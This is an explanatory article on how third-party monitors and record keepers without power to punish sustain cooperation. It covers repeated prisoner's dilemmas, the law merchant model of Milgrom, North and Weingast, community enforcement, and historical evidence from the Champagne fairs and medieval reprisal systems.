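# Third-party monitors and cooperation: how a verifier or record keeper without power to punish can sustain agreements

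## How can a party that punishes nobody make cooperation last?

A third-party monitor checks whether others have kept an agreement and reports what it finds, but imposes no penalty itself. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do this when they check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Notaries in medieval Italian city-states did part of the same job by recording contracts. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) took the heavy use of notaries as a sign that word of mouth alone did not keep merchants honest, and that a third party "without any binding authority" was still valuable.

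The usual explanation for how a written record can deter even cheats who face no fine or prison comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

Suppose two countries fish the same sea, and both know they would earn more over the years if each halved its catch. But neither can count the other's boats beyond the horizon, and if fish are scarce in five years, the cause could be overfishing or a run of warm winters. So each government has a reason to promise to cut its catch and then keep fishing as before.

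### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model such a bargain as a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately and gives each a reason to betray the other. Each side either keeps the agreement (is honest) or cheats. The table shows the payoff to the country that chooses the row, in the notation of Milgrom and colleagues.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
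|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 1 | −β |
| **Cheat** | α | 0 |

The temptation α is larger than 1, and β, the loss from being honest with a cheat, is larger than 0. The model also requires α − β to be less than 2, so a successful cheat gains less than the victim loses, and the pair's combined payoff is highest when both are honest.

If the countries face this choice only once, both cheat. If its partner is honest, a country gets α by cheating and only 1 by being honest. If its partner cheats, it gets 0 by cheating and −β by being honest. Cheating is better either way, so two sensible governments get 0 each when they could have had 1 each by being honest.

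### What repetition adds when everyone can see

In a repeated game, the sides face the same choice every period, such as every fishing season, and each can base its next move on what the other has done. How much this supports cooperation depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one. With an interest rate r, δ equals 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 10% gives a δ of about 0.91. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the relationship continues for another period, which is how experimenters usually implement it in the laboratory.

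Suppose each country adopts the following plan: keep to the quota as long as both have kept to it, and after any violation overfish for ever. A country that stays honest gets 1 now and 1 in every later period. The later payments are worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). A country that cheats gets α now and 0 from then on. Honesty is therefore the better choice when α is no larger than 1 + δ/(1 − δ), or

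α − 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the value of the future cooperation that the cheater gives up. Solving for δ gives δ ≥ (α − 1)/α.

With α = 2, cheating brings an extra 1, and the future is worth that much once δ reaches 0.5. *Lecture 15* (Ozdaglar, 2010), from a game theory course at MIT, works through this case. With α = 7, the extra gain is 6, and δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A pair with a δ of 0.8 would keep the first bargain but break the second, because their future together is worth 4, which is more than 1 but less than 6. If δ is the chance of another period, the condition means that the two sides must expect the relationship to last at least α periods, counting the present one.

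The threat is also believable, because once one country has decided to cheat for ever, the other's best reply is to cheat too. The two plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from its own plan while the other keeps to its own. Since no punishment in this game is harsher than permanent retaliation, if the condition fails, no other plan will make both sides honest in every period.

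Repetition sustains cooperation only if the countries don't know which season will be the last. If they do know, both will cheat in that season, since there is no later cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the season before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

### What happens when nobody can see

So far we have assumed that each country sees what the other did. Now suppose it cannot, and that damage to the stock appears too late, and is too mixed up with natural causes, to serve as evidence. Let V be the value to a country of all later periods. Its partner cannot respond to cheating it never learns about, so V is the same whether or not the country cheats today. The country gets 1 + V if it is honest and α + V if it cheats, so it does better by cheating, because α is larger than 1.

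Both countries cheat here even when they are patient, because cheating does not put their future relationship at risk. With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, for example, that relationship is worth 9 and the gain from cheating is worth 1.

Trade has a variant of the same problem. A merchant who receives bad cloth soon knows it, but the cheat's next customer does not. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants who constantly change partners can keep one another honest, because a new partner can punish a cheat as well as the victim can. This works only if news of who cheated spreads. They then consider the opposite extreme, in which the supply of traders is endless, no two ever meet twice, and nobody's conduct can affect how later partners behave, even indirectly. In every equilibrium, each trader cheats at every opportunity.

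A truthful report repairs this. Let a monitor publish, after each season, what each fleet really caught, and let the two countries change one word of their plan, so that they overfish for ever after the first *reported* violation. If a report of cheating appears when cheating has happened and at no other time, the sums come out as before and so does the threshold: δ ≥ 0.5 for α = 2, δ ≥ 6/7 for α = 7. The monitor has seized no boats and fined nobody. The cheat still loses the 9, because its partner stops holding back. (A monitor that is slow or sometimes wrong puts less of that future at stake.)

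When an agreement has more than two parties, the monitor's report also has to identify who cheated. If ten countries with a fishing agreement learn only that their total catch was too high, they don't know which of them to retaliate against. They can either punish everyone, including the innocent, or punish no one.

### Monitors, enforcers and mediators

A credit bureau is a monitor. It tells lenders whether somebody repaid earlier loans, and the lenders decide whether to lend again. A traffic warden who writes a parking ticket is an enforcer, a party that itself imposes the penalty. Many institutions do some of both, but the two jobs require different powers. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that the party that can collect information on violations may well not be the party that can act on it.

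A mediator recommends actions to the players, possibly in private, instead of reporting what they did. The standard example is a traffic light. *Correlated Equilibria*, a set of lecture notes by Roth (2017), gives a driver 1 for going while the other stops and 0 for stopping, and each driver loses 100 if both go. Without a signal, the drivers might each choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each stops with probability 100/101, and they earn 0 on average and occasionally crash. A light that gives each road green half the time earns each driver 0.5 on average with no crashes. Obeying it is in a driver's own interest as long as the other driver obeys, because a driver who goes on red meets one who is going on green. The light works by signaling who should go next, without using any record of how the drivers behaved before.

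### Why visibility makes cooperation possible but not certain

A monitor can restore the conditions for an honest equilibrium without bringing it about. Two countries that overfish every season regardless of the reports are also in equilibrium. If each expects the other to overfish, restraint earns −β, so accurate reports that both are cheating give neither a reason to stop. As Ozdaglar notes, repeated games typically have many equilibria, and the theory alone does not determine which one will occur.

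Laboratory evidence suggests that this is a serious limit. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. The participants saw every move their partner made, which is as much as a perfect monitor could tell them. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of players opened with cooperation where the condition above was met, against 14% where it was not. So even where the condition was met, about half the players opened by cheating when they had no need to. The cooperation rate there had been about the same in the first game, at 51%. With experience, players mostly learned to give up on cooperation where the condition was not met.

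Part of the explanation is β, which does not appear in the condition because the calculation assumes that the partner is following the honest plan. Real players cannot be sure of that, and they worry about what happens if they are wrong. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to have adopted the plan with the permanent threat or to cheat every time. Honesty is then the better choice only if δ is at least (α + β − 1)/(α + β). For α = 2 and β = 1, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. In the seventh game, 56% of players opened with cooperation when δ met the higher threshold, compared with 16% when it did not. Even when cheating is fully visible, cooperation is hard to start if being cheated does a player serious harm. One of the pooled experiments used α = 2, β = 8 and δ = 0.75, which is above the first threshold of 0.5 but below the second of 0.9, and very few people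 cooperated.

A public report can also help countries coordinate a punishment, even if it tells them nothing new. Suppose ten countries share a sea, and refusing to buy a cheat's fish hurts the cheat only if most of them refuse. Each will join the boycott if it expects the others to join. The other governments may all suspect the same country and still do nothing, because none knows what the rest think or where they draw the line between a violation and an honest miscount. If a monitor announces the violation publicly, and each government knows the others have heard, they can all treat the announcement as the signal to start the boycott.

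Johns (2012), in *Courts as Coordinators*, isolates this effect with a model of an international court whose rulings bind nobody and reveal no private information. The rulings still matter because they coordinate which state the others will punish. States with no stake in the dispute join in the punishment so that they can benefit from using the court later. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* similarly argues that ordinary citizens can sustain punishment only if they share a scheme that settles what is punishable. Johns's court is closer to the traffic light than to the credit bureau in that it coordinates behavior without revealing private information. Most real monitors probably do some of both, and it can be hard to tell from outside which one keeps people cooperating.

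### Keohane's argument about states

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane made the best-known case that this reasoning applies to governments. He argued that cooperation on trade and money could outlast America's fading dominance of the world economy, even if states are rational and selfish. Many scholars who shared that premise doubted that it could.

A used-car buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will offer less than a sound car is worth, so owners of sound cars keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. Governments face the same problem with promises. Each knows more about its own intentions than its partners do, so the partners discount its promises or refuse to deal. International regimes, the shared rules and procedures that states accept in an area such as trade, reduce this problem even though they leave penalties to the member states. They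 set standards for judging conduct, and their secretariats can supply unbiased information to all members more or less equally. In Keohane's account of how regimes overcome such failures, this is their most important function.

The book gives the example of a government whose manufacturers want import quotas on nuts and bolts. Considered alone, the quotas might be in the government's interest, but they would break the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Other members would notice, and the government might then have trouble opening foreign markets for its other goods, such as semiconductors.

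Keohane had little faith in formal retaliation. It harms the state that carries it out, and when a violation does a little harm to many countries, each would rather leave the response to another. By the time he wrote his book, GATT members had used the agreement's provisions for retaliation only once, without effect. He thought reputation mattered more, because a bad one harms the violator in particular and makes its next agreement harder to get. But he conceded in a footnote that reputation restrains a state only when its actions are not secret and others can still retaliate.

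The theory also does not imply that the agreements themselves are good. A good monitor would help a cartel just as well, by identifying which member is selling too much. The evidence in these chapters is also not a very strong test of the theory. Keohane cites Japanese fishermen, who seem to have mostly followed the rules of a North Pacific fisheries convention, but their compliance alone does not show that information caused it. He acknowledges that reasoning from what an institution does for its members can show that the institution was sufficient, but not that it was necessary.

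The theory also left open how institutions get their information. Dai observed in 2002, eighteen years after Keohane's book, that scholars had made little effort to find out, and that outside a few large and strong regimes, treaty organisations rarely do all the monitoring themselves. Most human rights bodies do little more than collect reports that governments write about themselves. Trade regimes apply their rules only when a member state files a complaint, and in many environmental regimes private campaign groups catch the violators. Dai traces the differences to whether governments share the interests of those whom a violation hurts, and to whether the victims can easily detect it. A cheated merchant can detect a violation easily because he knows what he paid for and what he got, whereas a country whose neighbour overfishes may not find out for years.

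## How does the law merchant model turn records into honest trade?

Milgrom and colleagues built their model to show how a cheat's next customer could learn about his past. They had in mind the traders of medieval Europe, who settled disputes under a private commercial code, the Law Merchant. The judges were local officials or merchants, and they could do little to a cheat from a distant city once he had gone home. This raises the question of why anyone would pay what such a judge said he owed.

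### When everybody knows everything

Suppose first that news travels perfectly through a community of traders who change partners every period. Each pair faces the same choice as the two fishing countries, where cheating an honest partner earns α and the victim gets −β. Everyone follows the same rule, which is to be honest unless your new partner broke the rule last period and you did not. In that case, you cheat him. A trader who breaks the rule by cheating must therefore be honest in the next period while his new partner cheats him, after which he is back in good standing.

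Cheating gains a trader α − 1 today but loses him 1 + β tomorrow, when he gets −β instead of 1. To deter him, δ must be at least (α − 1)/(1 + β). He must also be willing to take his punishment. If he takes it, he loses β today and earns 1 tomorrow. If he cheats back, he gets 0 today and −β tomorrow, because he has broken the rule again. He is willing to take the punishment if δ is at least β/(1 + β). Honest trade is an equilibrium under any system of pairing traders if δ is at least the larger of these two numbers (Theorem 1 of the paper).

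With α = 2 and β = 1, both thresholds are 0.5, the same as for two partners who deal only with each other forever. With β = 8, the second rises to about 0.89, because only a very patient trader will accept a loss of 8 to clear his name.

In this game, even a merchant with no grievance of his own gains by joining in the punishment, since he earns α from a partner who has to stay honest. A merchant who joins a boycott loses a sale, so he needs another reason to take part: failing to punish also breaks the rule, and he would be punished next.

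Trade can therefore stay honest even if nobody meets the same partner twice, as long as everyone knows what a new partner did last time. Merchants in long-distance trade would not know this. Theorem 2 covers the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever finds out and everyone always cheats. The setting for this case comes from the economist Robert Townsend. Two endless columns of traders file past each other in opposite directions, and each trader meets a new partner every period.

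### What the judge does

The authors keep the two columns and add a judge, whom they also call the law merchant. Each trade now has up to six steps:

1. Either trader may pay Q to ask the judge about the other. The judge says only whether that person has an unpaid judgment. Both traders know who asked and what the answer was.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. Either may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in step 1.
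4. If the person appealing was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards him a sum J.
5. The cheat may pay, at a cost to himself of f(J), or refuse, at no cost. Paying costs him at least J, and more if some of the value disappears when he turns his assets into a payment.
6. If he refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

The model assumes that this judge never makes mistakes or takes bribes, though the paper later relaxes the assumption about bribes. He is a monitor rather than an enforcer because he sets the amount owed but cannot collect it.

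Under the traders' plan, anyone with a clean record makes a query. If both traders have made queries and both have clean records, they trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which the paper interprets as a refusal to trade. Victims appeal, and a cheat pays what he owes unless he already has another unpaid judgment.

### Does each step pay?

The plan is an equilibrium only if every step is worth taking for the person who must take it. The steps are easiest to check backwards, starting from the payment.

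Suppose a cheat owes J. If he refuses to pay, later partners will find the judgment and turn him away, so he earns 0 from then on. If he pays, he loses f(J) now but keeps earning 1 − Q, the profit from an honest trade minus the price of the query, in every later period. Those profits are worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. He pays if f(J) is no larger than this amount.

The victim expects the cheat to pay, so he appeals if J is at least C. Since f rises with the size of the judgment, this is the same as f(J) ≥ f(C).

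A trader considering cheating expects that his victim will appeal and that he will have to pay. He would gain α − 1 by cheating and lose f(J) by paying, so he has nothing to gain overall if f(J) is at least α − 1.

Finally, a trader is willing to make the query as long as Q is no more than 1, because the query costs Q and leads to an honest trade worth 1, while skipping it yields 0. This adds no new requirement, because if Q were above 1, the cheat would have no future profits to protect and would never pay.

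Together these conditions give Theorem 3:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The judgment has to be large enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay it than give up trading. If queries and appeals were free, the judge could set f(J) equal to α − 1, and the condition would become α − 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ). Two countries that share a sea forever and see each other's every catch face the same condition, so without fees, strangers who will never meet again can be honest at the same level of patience as permanent partners.

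Milgrom and colleagues give three numerical examples, all assuming that half of any payment is lost before it reaches the recipient. The last column below gives the threshold for permanent partners who see everything.

| Temptation α | Query Q | Appeal C | Cost to the cheat f(J) | Victim receives J | Lowest δ | Lowest δ, permanent partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
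| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the last row, a cheat gains 6 more than he would from an honest trade. A judgment of 3 costs him 6, which cancels the gain. (The paper's table lists the 6 as the "penalty or judgment", but it is the cheat's loss, not the victim's award.) The victim spends 3 on his appeal and receives 3, so he breaks even on the appeal and recovers none of his original loss. With δ at 0.9 and Q at one third, the cheat's future trade is worth nine periods of net profit at 2/3 each, which is also 6, so he is just willing to pay the judgment to keep a clean record.

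The conditions for honest trade are only just met in this example. At a δ of 0.85, the cheat's future is worth only about 3.8, and he would not pay the debt. At 0.95 it is worth about 12.7, and the judge could award the victim anything from 3 to 6.3. The loss on transfers matters just as much. If three quarters of a payment were lost instead of half, a cheat with a δ of 0.9 would agree to pay at most enough to give the victim 1.5, which is too little to justify an appeal costing 3. According to the paper, this problem is likely where merchants live far apart, or where their wealth consists of land or family connections.

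### Paying for an answer that never changes

If everyone follows the plan, nobody cheats, nobody owes anything, and every query gets the same answer, so a trader seems to have little reason to keep paying for queries. His checking mostly benefits other people, because would-be cheats stay honest only if they expect their next partner to check. If he skips a query, only his current partner will ever know.

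The rule about appeals solves this problem. Only a trader who has made a query can appeal, so a partner who sees that a trader has not made one can cheat him without risk, and does. Merchants therefore pay for queries to secure their own right to appeal, and in doing so they help police the market for everyone else. The fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes.

Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, nobody appeals, and the traders never spend C or lose anything on transfers. But they spend Q on every trade, so each earns 1 − Q per period instead of 1. Routine checks therefore need to be cheap, while an investigation can be expensive as long as victims would still find it worth requesting. In real trade, honest merchants also disagree about what they agreed to, as the authors acknowledge, and each of those disputes would cost something to settle.

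The authors use the same reasoning to explain why state courts eventually replaced private judges. A court that can seize a cheat's goods or jail him does not depend on other merchants to shun him, so merchants no longer have to ask about each other and they save Q on every trade. On this account, contracts were already enforceable, and the state made enforcement cheaper, with a saving that grew as trade did. The argument assumes that state courts cost about as much to run as private ones and that governments can collect the taxes for them efficiently. It also assumes that the private system existed, but Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the French trade fairs that inspired the model.

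### Why the record can be so short

The judge tells a merchant only whether a stranger has an unpaid judgment. He doesn't report past trades or past cheating, so a cheat who has paid looks the same as someone who never cheated. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, considers the paper's key result to be that merchants need adequate information, not complete information. By that standard, a blockchain that stores every transaction holds more information than merchants need.

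The record can be this short because the judge has already considered what both sides did. He awards damages only to an honest trader whose partner cheated. When a merchant shuns somebody with an unpaid judgment, both count as cheating in the model, so neither has a claim and the merchant's record stays clean. Without a judge, a newcomer who heard that this merchant had cheated would have to find out whom he cheated and whether that person deserved it, which could mean tracing former partners across Europe.

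### Could strangers manage without a record keeper?

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed how people can cooperate even if they know only their own experience. Unlike the endless columns, this community has a fixed number of members, who meet at random each period and cannot recognise one another. Each member is honest until he sees any cheating, and from then on he cheats everyone he meets.

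One act of cheating then spreads. The victim cheats his next partner, who cheats the one after, and at first the number of cheats roughly doubles every period. In a community of 1,000, a single cheat turns nearly two thirds of the traders into cheats within ten periods and almost all of them within twelve. Eventually others cheat the trader who started it, and a trader who is patient enough will stay honest to avoid this. Cheating would take only about one period longer to spread through a community of 2,000. As Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, traders therefore do not need to be much more patient in a large town than in a small one.

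But victims may not want to respond by cheating others. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, gives the example of someone who meets a cheat in the first period. That person can work out that hardly anyone else is cheating yet, so may do better to stay honest and slow the spread. Kandori's result avoids this problem by requiring a β large enough to make honesty too dangerous once cheats are about, but in a big community that β would have to be implausibly large. One slip also ends all honest trade for good. Milgrom and colleagues cite an early version of this work and repeat its author's description of the system as "brittle".

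Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that occasional amnesties can make it less brittle. After each period everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all forget the past and start again. Frequent amnesties make cheating less frightening, but they also make victims more willing to retaliate, because the only reason to hold back was to stop cheating from spreading, and the next amnesty will do that anyway. Ellison set the odds of an amnesty so that a trader is indifferent between cheating and honesty when everyone else is honest. Once others have started cheating, one more cheat makes less difference, so a victim prefers to retaliate. If the traders are patient enough, this works for every α and β, and rare mistakes do little harm because an amnesty soon follows.

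The scheme still fails if a small share of traders always cheat. Wolitzky describes a result, proved with Takuo Sugaya, in which each trader has a small chance of being such a cheat. If the community is large enough, average earnings fall almost to what people would get if everyone cheated, however patient the traders are. This happens because a large community already contains many cheats, so an ordinary trader can start cheating too with little effect on how others treat him.

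A record keeper is less vulnerable to this because a judgment attaches to one person's name, so other merchants avoid that person and go on trading honestly among themselves. But the law merchant model has its own weakness, because a victim appeals in the expectation that the cheat will pay. If the only people who cheat are those who never pay, a victim who realises this will avoid the cost of an appeal, and the judge will have nothing to record. Making complaints free, or rewarding people for making them, would probably help.

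### How much does a record need to contain?

In a result closer to the law merchant, Kandori also proved that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the labels change according to fixed rules. In a population as large as an online marketplace's, strangers need some such label to trade, because contagion would take far too long to get back to the cheat.

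Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, compared records that list only what a trader did with records that also list what his partners did to him. If a record lists only the trader's own actions, cheating an honest partner leaves the same mark as cheating a known cheat who deserved it. Call the future business he loses from such a mark X. He will be honest with honest partners only if X is more than α − 1, his gain from cheating them. He will punish a known cheat only if X is less than β, his loss from being honest with one. If α − 1 is at least β, no value of X meets both conditions, and the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers to follow the plan is the one in which everyone always cheats. This happens even in the mild example of α = 2 and β = 1. If β is larger than α − 1, cooperation is possible, but only under some further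 conditions.

Recording the partner's action as well solves this problem, because people can then tell whether a trader cheated an honest partner or retaliated against a cheat. If people trade for a long time and recording errors are rare, this information is enough to keep almost everyone honest in any prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has to check the records of a trader's past partners, or of those partners' partners.

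Traders can also do without this extra information if they are free to walk away from a deal and doing so leaves both worse off than an honest trade would. Nobody is tempted to walk away from an honest partner, so the record does not need to show who had a good reason to leave. This may be why many real communities shun cheats instead of cheating them back.

Even a bare count of past cheating can support some cooperation. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) allows for errors in the count and treats a trader as in good standing until he has K marks against him. Honest traders soon lose their standing through errors if K is too low, but if it is too high, a trader with a clean record can cheat several times without losing it. The scheme works only if α − 1 is less than β/(1 + β), and even then the share of people who cooperate cannot exceed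 β/(1 + β) when lives are long and errors are rare. With α = 1.5 and β = 2.5, this limit is about 71%.

In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), traders have even less information. Before each trade, each person sees a small random sample of their partner's past actions, and a few traders follow fixed habits. If the traders are very patient and β is larger than α − 1, a sample of two actions is enough to sustain cooperation. People cooperate if they see no cheating, sometimes cheat if they see one instance, and cheat if they see two.

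They also varied what the sample contains. If it shows only that a past trade ended in a dispute, and not who was at fault, cooperation requires α − 1 to be less than (1 + β)/2. With a temptation of 7, as in the last row of the table above, the victim's loss must exceed 11. But if the sample shows only how the partner treated people who were honest with him, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma. The judge's record of unpaid judgments is very close to this, since it contains only cases in which somebody cheated an honest trader. A list of accusations would take less work to compile, but it would support honest trade in fewer situations.

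### How traders can escape their records

All these results depend on bad marks staying on the record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) studies what happens when people can delete them, as when a restaurant bribes a customer to take down a bad review. In this model, a player sees the signal his latest action produced and decides whether to keep or erase it. Others see the signals he has kept, but not how many times he has played.

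If players can delete the latest entry in their records, those who expect to stay in the game for a very long time almost never cooperate. A player who cheats can delete the entry and keep his current record, so cheating never makes his prospects worse. His only reason to be honest is to improve his record, and that reason disappears once the record is as good as it can be. If players stay long enough, either most of them reach the best possible record or they had little reason to cooperate while building it.

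Some cooperation survives if people stay for a moderate time and α − 1 is larger than β, the case in which permanent records of a trader's own actions fail. Pei constructs an equilibrium with juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have done so at least once. Seniors cheat everyone, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Juniors accept being cheated so that they can become seniors. If people stay too long, there are so many seniors that becoming one is no longer worthwhile. In the law merchant model, by contrast, only the judge can change the record, and a trader can clear a judgment only by paying it.

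A cheat may also abandon his record and come back under a new name. Wolitzky discusses work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick on this problem in online markets. Because a cheat can always start again as a newcomer, the threat of a bad record deters him only if newcomers are treated worse than established traders. In one solution, newcomers have to accept unfavourable terms from established traders until they become established themselves. This discourages cheats from starting again, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers.

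A medieval merchant who cheated in one town could move to another. Milgrom and colleagues consider it a weakness that their model covers only a single trading centre and does not explain how merchants elsewhere would learn of the cheating. They suggest that merchant guilds and the consulates of the Italian city-states helped to fill this gap.

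## Do real markets and experiments bear the theory out?

The law merchant model draws heavily on the Champagne fairs, a cycle of six fairs a year in four towns of what is now north-eastern France. Each fair lasted about six weeks, so the market was open for most of the year. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth and wool, Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries, and for much of the thirteenth century the fairs were Europe's most important market for international trade. Historians who have studied them find that keeping order there involved plenty of force, not just private judges with a list of unpaid judgments. The fairs are therefore not the strong evidence they would otherwise be that a monitor can support a large market without force.

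### Who kept order at the Champagne fairs?

Edwards and Ogilvie found no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and a foreign merchant could bring a case to most of them. By the 1170s, the counts had also appointed fair-wardens, who later registered contracts and heard complaints from unpaid creditors. By the 1260s, the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. A merchant who disliked their ruling could appeal to the count's highest court and, after Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, to the Parlement in Paris. A Genoese merchant appealed in 1306 after the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian.

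Merchants could also go to a town court or a church court. The towns had good reason to attract them, because court fees were their only regular income. At Provins, a priory took over all justice for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and so many merchants wanted its judgment that it sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to be impartial. The counts had their own reason to protect merchants, since the fairs brought them a large income. In 1148, a French nobleman robbed some money-changers on their way to Provins, and the count demanded compensation for them, arguing that such crimes would ruin his fairs.

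The fair-wardens combined two jobs that the model separates. They kept records, as a monitor does, but they could also punish a cheat within their reach, even if no other merchant ever heard what he had done.

Milgrom and colleagues knew some of this. They wrote that a merchant had to be in good standing to enter a fair, and that the authorities would jail anyone they caught cheating. They thought this replaced the query in their model, because anyone at the fair must have paid what he owed. Greif, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, objects that if the authorities could recognise and jail a cheat, he would stay away for fear of prison, whether or not other merchants were willing to shun him. Greif also doubts that the authorities could recognise a cheat, because merchants had no reliable proof of identity, forged documents were common, and many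 traders did business through agents. The model also doesn't explain what would stop a local peasant from visiting a fair once, taking out a loan and disappearing.

Prison only deters merchants who might come back, however. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid their debts because the only way to escape the courts was to avoid the fairs forever, and the fairs offered profits that no other market could match. This is close to the reasoning in the law merchant model, where a cheat pays a judgment if his future trade is worth more than the payment. But in their account, the courts keep him away rather than the other merchants. Edwards and Ogilvie offer this only as a possible answer, and it would be hard to confirm from court records, which contain little evidence of why people paid.

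They also point to the fairs' decline. Taxes on five of the six fairs yielded 5,800 livres around 1275 but 1,760 around 1310. In between, the French king went to war with Flanders, arrested Italian merchants and held them until they paid for their release, and banned exports of wool and undyed cloth. The collapse shows how much the fairs depended on a ruler who treated foreign merchants well. It is weaker evidence about how contracts were enforced, because merchants who fear arrest will stay at home no matter who settles their disputes.

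### Did merchants have a law of their own?

Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, rejects a larger account of medieval trade that includes the Champagne fairs. She argues that merchants across Europe had no single customary law that they had made themselves and applied in their own courts. As far as anyone knows, the phrase "law merchant" first appeared in the late thirteenth century, and only in England. It referred mainly to the quicker procedure and different rules of evidence in certain courts, which local people could use as well as travelling merchants. In a charter of 1303, the king promised merchants speedy justice under the law merchant, but he also told officials to judge contracts by the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made them.

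The idea of a universal merchant law spread in seventeenth-century England, during a struggle over which courts should hear commercial cases. Gerard Malynes, who wanted the cases to go to courts that followed Roman law, promoted the idea in a popular handbook of 1622, and later lawyers and historians accepted his account. Kadens searched merchant manuals in six languages and did not find a body of customary sales law for long-distance traders. Such a law would have had little use before about 1150, because most traders were farmers, craftsmen or fishermen who sold their surplus directly to consumers. Kadens (2004) argues that where merchants did have customs of their own, these worked within a framework of police power and might have failed without it.

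Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that the debate over medieval merchant law has gone on for at least 120 years, and that archival research has produced virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. But he thinks critics have mostly attacked an extreme version of the idea, in which merchant law was independent of territorial states. Supporters of a softer version hold that merchant law was largely customary and much the same everywhere. Dyble thinks merchants' practices gradually supplied new legal principles over a long period, and that these supporters mistake that process for a finished body of law.

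Much of this argument does not contradict the model. The model's judge could be a public official, and he could apply a different rule in every town as long as the merchants knew which one. But the model requires that he have no power to collect, and that merchants pay him because they fear losing trade. The evidence against the model as history is that some public courts could seize goods and imprison debtors.

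Milgrom and colleagues had protected themselves to some extent. They called their model "a stylization", not set in a particular place or at a particular date, and expected historians to find important things missing. Their core claim was that institutions sometimes arise to make reputation work better by spreading information, and they thought this almost beyond dispute. One of their examples was the public stocks of seventeenth-century New England, which told a town which merchants had cheated. (The stocks also hurt and humiliated the person in them, so they are not a clean example of information at work.)

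The theorem proves only that a judge without coercive power *could* keep strangers honest, so it holds even if no such judge ever existed. But the paper also said that many key features of the model matched practices at the fairs, and economists and legal scholars have since used the fairs to argue that trade can flourish without public courts. The history of the fairs does not support that conclusion. The theory also loses its most famous example, so evidence that a pure monitor can work in practice has to come from elsewhere.

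### Could a whole town answer for one merchant?

In 1238, a woman named Beatrice asked the court in Florence to retaliate against Pisa because the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and the court granted her request. Greif uses this case to illustrate the community responsibility system, his explanation of how strangers from different cities could trust each other.

Under this system, a merchant whom a foreign borrower hasn't repaid complains to his own city's court. The court asks the debtor's city to compensate him. If it refuses, the court seizes the goods of anyone from that city who is within reach. The debtor's city can then pay and recover the money from the debtor, or give up trading with the other city. If the trade is worth more than the debt, the debtor's city pays. The courts don't have to be fair-minded for this to work. Pisa's judges have good reason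 to punish a Pisan who cheats a Florentine even if they care only about Pisans, because he puts every other Pisan's goods at risk.

This deals with a difficulty that the law merchant model avoids by assuming that traders live forever. If a merchant's last deal is known in advance, honest trade with him unravels, just as cooperation does between two countries that know which fishing season will be their last. A city has no known last deal, because its younger merchants will want to go on trading after the cheat has retired.

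In Greif's model, each merchant lives for a fixed number of periods, but honest lending can still be an equilibrium under two conditions. First, for the borrowers' city, future trade plus the goods that the lenders' city could seize must be worth more than the debt and the costs of the dispute. Second, for the lenders' city, future lending must be worth more than all the foreign goods it could seize today. Otherwise it would do better to seize the goods and let the trade end.

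Two courts will sometimes disagree in good faith about whether a debtor has paid. Trade then has to stop for a while, even though nobody may have cheated. If the borrowers' city paid every claim, lenders would invent claims, and if the lenders' city never seized anything, borrowers would deny real debts. A temporary halt discourages each side from misreporting what its court found, because it would lose trade by doing so.

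The documents suggest people used this system widely. In the early 1130s, Henry I of England allowed Londoners to take goods from the town, village or county of anyone who owed them money and would neither pay nor come to London to dispute the debt. By 1256, cities with 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Of the 44 commercial treaties that survive from Florence up to 1300, 33 mention the practice. Between 1280 and 1298, Florence was also involved in 36 known cases of dispute, seizure or suspended trade with as many as 25 cities.

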